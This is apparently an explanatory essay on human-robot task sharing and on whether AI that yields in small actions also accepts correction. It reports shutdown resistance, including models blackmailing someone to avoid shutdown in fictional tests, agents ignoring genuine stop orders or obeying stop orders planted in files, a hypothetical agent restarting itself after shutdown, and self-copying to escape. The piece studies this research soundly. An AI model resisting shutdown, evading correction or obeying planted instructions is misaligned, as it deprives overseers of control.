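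Vaccaro and colleagues included only studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so their results predate today's models. The pattern they found suggests that as AI overtakes people at more kinds of decision, giving a human the final say will lower accuracy more often. It doesn't show who should lead in physical work, where the Waterloo robot was still much slower than its partners.

In the robot-arm and wildfire studies described earlier, however, people and AI together did better than either alone. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups combining people and AI were more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two make different errors.

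A majority vote shows why combining judgements can help. Suppose two doctors are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no diagnosis and an AI is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 83% of the time, better than any of the three alone. If the doctors always make the same mistakes, they outvote the AI whenever it disagrees with them, and accuracy falls to 70%. Nobody leads in such a vote, so its success supports combining judgements, not putting either side in charge.

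### Following a robot that is wrong

A follower's performance depends on the leader, and people may follow a bad one. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide people under ordinary conditions, then set off fire alarms and filled the area with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate poorly a few minutes earlier.

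The researchers had wanted to know whether people would trust a rescue robot at all. Afterwards, one of them, Alan Wagner, said a more important question might be "how to prevent them from trusting these robots too much", according to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016). Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, still concludes that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't. The participants may have trusted the robot partly because they trusted the researchers to keep them safe, which would make the result less alarming. But people in a real building may similarly trust whoever installed the robot.

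The Waterloo study can't rule out the same problem. The researchers told participants that the robot might sometimes make a bad decision, but its decisions were always correct, so nobody had to notice a wrong instruction and refuse it. Participants' trust in the robot grew over the session, and in this case that trust was justified.

Following can also make people less attentive, a problem known as automation complacency. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on it in 2010. Suppose a robot's plans are wrong 1% of the time and an attentive person catches 80% of the errors, so 2 bad plans in every 1,000 get through. If a better robot is wrong only 0.4% of the time, but people stop checking carefully and catch only 20% of its errors, about 3 bad plans in every 1,000 get through.

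People who rarely plan may also lose the skill, and with it the ability to recognise a bad plan. None of these task-sharing experiments lasted long enough to measure that. If it happens, a team that does better now with the robot in charge could do worse later when the robot fails and a person has to take over.

### Control as a benefit in itself

Even if a robot leads better, some people will want to lead, and that wish matters apart from its effect on the team. How much it should matter depends partly on who is worse off when they lead. In a workshop, one person's poor planning delays colleagues, while someone who takes an extra minute to put on their own shoes with a robot's help usually delays only themselves.

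Disabled people have a particularly strong claim to this kind of control, because a device that takes over may make decisions about their bodies and homes all day. The man with quadriplegia who tested a robot arm at home finished faster with shared control but ranked steering alone first. If he values steering the arm himself, a designer who measures only time will miss what matters to him.

Respecting users' preferences means letting them choose who leads and change their mind, rather than making everyone lead. In *Adapting robot task planning to user preferences*, Canal, Alenyà and Torras developed a robot that helps people put on shoes. It asks the user a few simple questions and adapts its behaviour to the answers, because people who need such help differ in their abilities and in what they want. A user who is tired one day may want the robot to proceed without instructions, but want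 to direct every movement the next day.

This argument is weaker when other people are at risk. A person's wish to be in charge doesn't entitle them to endanger a colleague by overruling a robot that is right. The argument is also weaker when the user doesn't know how often they make mistakes, though telling them should come before taking control away.

### An experiment with assigned roles

Researchers could separate the two beliefs by asking people whether they want to lead and then assigning roles at random, so that half of each group gets the role it didn't want. If human leaders improve teams, teams led by a human should do better whether or not that person wanted to lead. If teams do better when people get the role they prefer, those who wanted to follow should do as well under the robot as those who wanted to lead do in charge.

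The experiment would also have to separate having control from doing the work of planning. A third group could choose among several good plans that the robot had prepared. If these people were as satisfied as those who wrote their own plans, and their teams were as fast as those the robot led, then what people prefer would conflict much less with what makes teams fast.

The robot should make some mistakes on purpose, so that researchers can count how many of them participants catch. The study should last months and involve people who do the job for a living. Researchers should occasionally switch the robot off for a day to see whether participants can still plan without it. A separate version in disabled people's homes should let them decide beforehand what counts as success, since for some of them that will include doing the task themselves.

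## Whether giving way in single actions makes an AI open to correction

Some participants in Gombolay and colleagues' workshop wanted the robot to assign the tasks while a person kept the authority to override it. This arrangement works only if the robot accepts being overridden. Researchers disagree about whether a machine that gives way on small matters is also likely to accept correction on large ones.

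### One root or two properties

On one view, yielding in traffic and accepting shutdown both come from uncertainty about what people want. A car that can't tell whether someone means to cross slows down and watches, and the robot in the off-switch game does not disable its off switch because the action it is considering might do harm. If this view is right, better methods for estimating people's wishes, and for recognising when an estimate is poor, should help with both.

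*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a related argument by the safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that training a model to defer, and penalising it for avoiding shutdown, would plausibly push it towards stable corrigibility, or openness to correction. He calls corrigibility a broad "basin" because small errors would tend to correct themselves. The paper adds that no result yet settles whether he is right.

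On the other view, giving way in single actions and being open to correction are separate properties, and engineers must build and test each one. A machine can be unsure where a person wants to walk and still be certain that it should keep running. Critch and Krueger distinguish between deferring to people when they are more likely to be right and deferring because they want to stay in control, even if they are mistaken this time. Suppose the person is right in 95 of 100 disagreements. A machine that always knew who was right would behave identically under both rules in those 95 cases, so observers would learn little about which rule it follows from ordinary encounters.

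*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives some experimental support to the second view. In one of its simple grid worlds, an agent that picks unripe fruit under supervision receives an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit. An agent whose goal is to pick as much fruit as possible therefore has a reason to avoid the update. Standard training didn't produce agents that accepted correction, but a method that rewrites the agent's goal did. None of these agents had first learned to yield in small things, so the experiment doesn't test whether that would have helped.

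### Four combinations

A machine can yield or assert itself in a single action, and it can accept or resist correction. The two examples in the top row are invented.

| | Accepts correction | Resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Yields in the moment | A robot pulls its arms back from a person's hand and stops when its supervisor switches it off | An office agent asks its user about every meeting but restarts itself after an administrator shuts it down |
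| Asserts itself in the moment | The F-16's ground-collision system takes the controls without asking, but the pilot can override it | An AI model in a fictional test blackmails an engineer to avoid being shut down |

If the two behaviours have the same cause, most machines should fall in the top-left or bottom-right cell. The F-16 system is a weak exception, because it is too simple to plan how to keep control. The office agent would be the easiest to misjudge, because its user would see it being considerate every day and might never see it restart.

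### Who obeyed California's order

Waymo's cars seem to belong in the same category as the F-16 system. They drove past school buses and into closed lanes, but they left the freeways after California's order.

But California's regulator dealt with Waymo, which obeyed the order and decided where its cars could drive. Nothing suggests that the cars' software considered the order or could have refused it. The episode is good evidence that a regulator can correct a company, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a more capable machine would accept correction.

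Some AI systems might have ways to avoid shutdown that a car lacks. Critch and Krueger warn that a simple procedure for suspending activity and powering down might work on many systems but fail on one that can first copy itself and run the copies. Even among simpler systems, handing control from a car to its driver may not be a good model for handing over automated air traffic control, where several people must coordinate as they take over.

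### Whether trained deference carries over

Language models provide a more direct test, because researchers can train them in one situation and observe them in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, the model could use the threat to prevent its own shutdown.

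The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples. The amounts are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
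| An AI advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the tests. To produce better examples, the researchers gave the model temporary instructions while it wrote them. The most effective instructions were to argue openly against rules the model found unjust but leave the final decision to humans.

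In the advice examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI helped them think it through. The AI faced no dilemma of its own and used no tools, yet the training carried over to situations where it did both. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution.

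Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of those audits. These results support the view that giving way in single actions and being open to correction share a root, but only if the model learns the reasons for deferring. A robot arm that learns to retreat by copying thousands of movements sees examples but isn't given the reasons for them, much like the training that had the least effect here.

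The study also didn't train a model to yield on small matters and then test whether it would accept shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized models, and they acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, which showed that some methods carry over much better than others on particular tests. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes it harder to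 check whether a model has learned a reason or only a behaviour.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defends the idea that good conduct carries over to new situations. It criticises a mathematical argument for shutdown resistance that assumes training places no constraints on what a model does in such situations. The paper argues that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This answers the extreme assumption, but even a close resemblance between situations doesn't guarantee the same conduct. The models that still misbehaved 15% of the time had been trained on dilemmas very similar to the tests.

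What a model learns from an example also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing different statements of how they should behave. Two models could then adopt different values after identical alignment training.

### When agents ask and when they stop

Language-model agents often carry on when they should ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested computer-operating agents with different kinds of user, who sometimes left requirements out of their requests. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Across all models, only 24% of questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

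On tasks that involved taking action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the work first, but in 16% when the user told them to act. This suggests that much of their asking comes from the user's instructions rather than their own doubts.

Other studies found similar problems. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that when the limits on their work were unclear, agents seldom asked for clarification and kept to those limits less well. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier work in which agents tended to invent missing details. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the task description with a row of x's, and agents sometimes noted that the task was missing but went ahead anyway. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), users added to, revised or withdrew parts of a request while an agent was using a website, and even capable agents often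 kept acting on outdated assumptions.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that an agent keeps control of the task when it asks for clarification, so asking is not the same as accepting correction.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models accept correction. The researchers inserted an order to stop into recordings of agents at work and noted how each model responded. Seven models each faced six versions of the order at ten points in each of 150 recordings, or 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their trusted operator.

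The models usually obeyed the order. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on software repairs, 3.6% of those based on command-line tasks, and 1.4% of those based on real developers' conversations. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the order was genuine. Some failures look more like confusion than resistance. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 treated a warning about its budget as a deadline, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

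Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and other tests in which they hid a false order to stop in a file or search result that the agent read. The table shows the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Didn't obey a genuine order, signature check available | Didn't obey a genuine order, no check | Obeyed a planted order, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
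| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Accepting correction includes recognising who is entitled to give it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone, so it might seem highly corrigible in a test that used only genuine orders. Claude Fable 5 came closest to telling who was entitled to correct it. It ignored nearly all the planted orders and many unsigned genuine ones, but obeyed every genuine order when it could check the signature.

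Two of these models, GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B, gave the person the first move equally often in the maze study described earlier. Yet with the signature check available, Qwen failed to obey 11.7% of genuine orders in command-line tasks, compared with 0.3% for GPT 5.6 Sol. This supports the view that giving way in single actions and being open to correction are separate properties. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, their failure rates on software repairs differed by less than one percentage point, and the maze instructions never identified their partner as human.

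### A claim to space and a claim to control

A robot can give way to a pedestrian by going around them, because the pedestrian's claim is only to a piece of road for a few seconds. A supervisor has a claim to decide what the robot does from now on, so a robot that goes around its supervisor, for example by taking a route where the shutdown command can't reach it, has evaded correction. A method that teaches machines to avoid conflicts with people could therefore be useful around pedestrians but harmful when someone is trying to stop the machine.

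People may also give an agent conflicting instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to finish a report and the company that runs the agent orders it to stop. If the agent's only rule is to give way to people, it can't decide what to do, because yielding to the user means resisting the company. A car can often satisfy everyone on the road by stopping, but this agent needs to know whose authority ranks higher, and it can't work that out just from being uncertain about what people want.

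### Many small hand-overs

People could still lose control even if a machine yielded well and accepted every correction. They might hand over one decision at a time, each for a good reason, until they no longer understood enough to know when to step in.

Suppose an organisation hands AI 5% of its remaining decisions each month, choosing only those that AI makes better than people do. After a year, people still make 54% of the decisions. After five years they make about 5%, although nobody proposed handing over 95%.

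Software developers already make such hand-overs. The programmer Simon Willison argues that asking people to approve an agent's actions every few steps won't make the agent safe, because people tire of being asked and click "OK". He would rather have software approve the actions, though he notes that the system he discusses would still have missed 11% of the harmful ones in a test. According to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users of that coding agent approve more of its actions automatically, but also interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. That is reassuring as long as they can still tell when something is wrong. By September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

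The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). If that happens, people could keep the formal authority to correct machines without knowing when to use it.

### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of AI companies have argued publicly about this worry. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue, for example, that people should drive much less once driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured giving AI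 decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and Castro reports that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

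Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei said no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposed letting AI govern, but thought it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with that complaint.

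Both sides say they oppose giving AI authority over society, and both sell systems that take over tasks. Amodei's distinction is sound, because California's order shows that people can let software do the driving and still take it off the freeway. But the regulator could act because anyone can see that a car has entered a closed lane, and mistakes in research or finance may be much harder to spot. The distinction also leaves unclear when a long series of completed tasks amounts to governing. Amodei does propose one limit, which is meaningful human supervision when AI helps build its successors, because otherwise their abilities could grow faster than people can control.

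Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the larger danger is resignation. In a lecture reported by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the main force in society. He said people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If he is right, people may give up control without anyone having argued that they should.

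### Training one and testing the other

Researchers could test the two views by training three copies of the same model. The first would learn only to give way in single actions: asking when a request is unclear, letting the user go first, and dropping a plan when the user changes it. Its training examples would never mention shutdown, oversight or retraining. The second would learn only to obey genuine orders to stop. The third would get the same amount of unrelated training. Researchers would then test all three copies on both giving way and obeying orders to stop, using tasks the copies hadn't seen.

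If yielding and accepting correction have a common cause, the first copy should obey genuine orders more often than the third, and the second should be better than the third at judging when to ask. If they are separate, each copy should improve only at what it practised.

The tests would need planted orders as well as genuine ones. Suppose the third copy ignores 12% of genuine orders and obeys 5 of 32 planted ones. If the first copy ignores 4% of genuine orders and still obeys only 5 of the planted ones, learning to yield has made it more open to correction. If it instead obeys 25 of them, it has mostly learned to do what anyone tells it.

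A fourth copy would get the same examples of yielding as the first, with explanations of why an AI might be wrong about what people want. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that this copy would apply what it learned more broadly, in situations unlike the examples.

Researchers should then tell the first and fourth copies exactly what the user wants and have the operator order them to stop anyway. If the copies obey less often than when they were unsure, their acceptance of correction depends on that uncertainty. Designers would then have to train models separately to stop even when they are confident.
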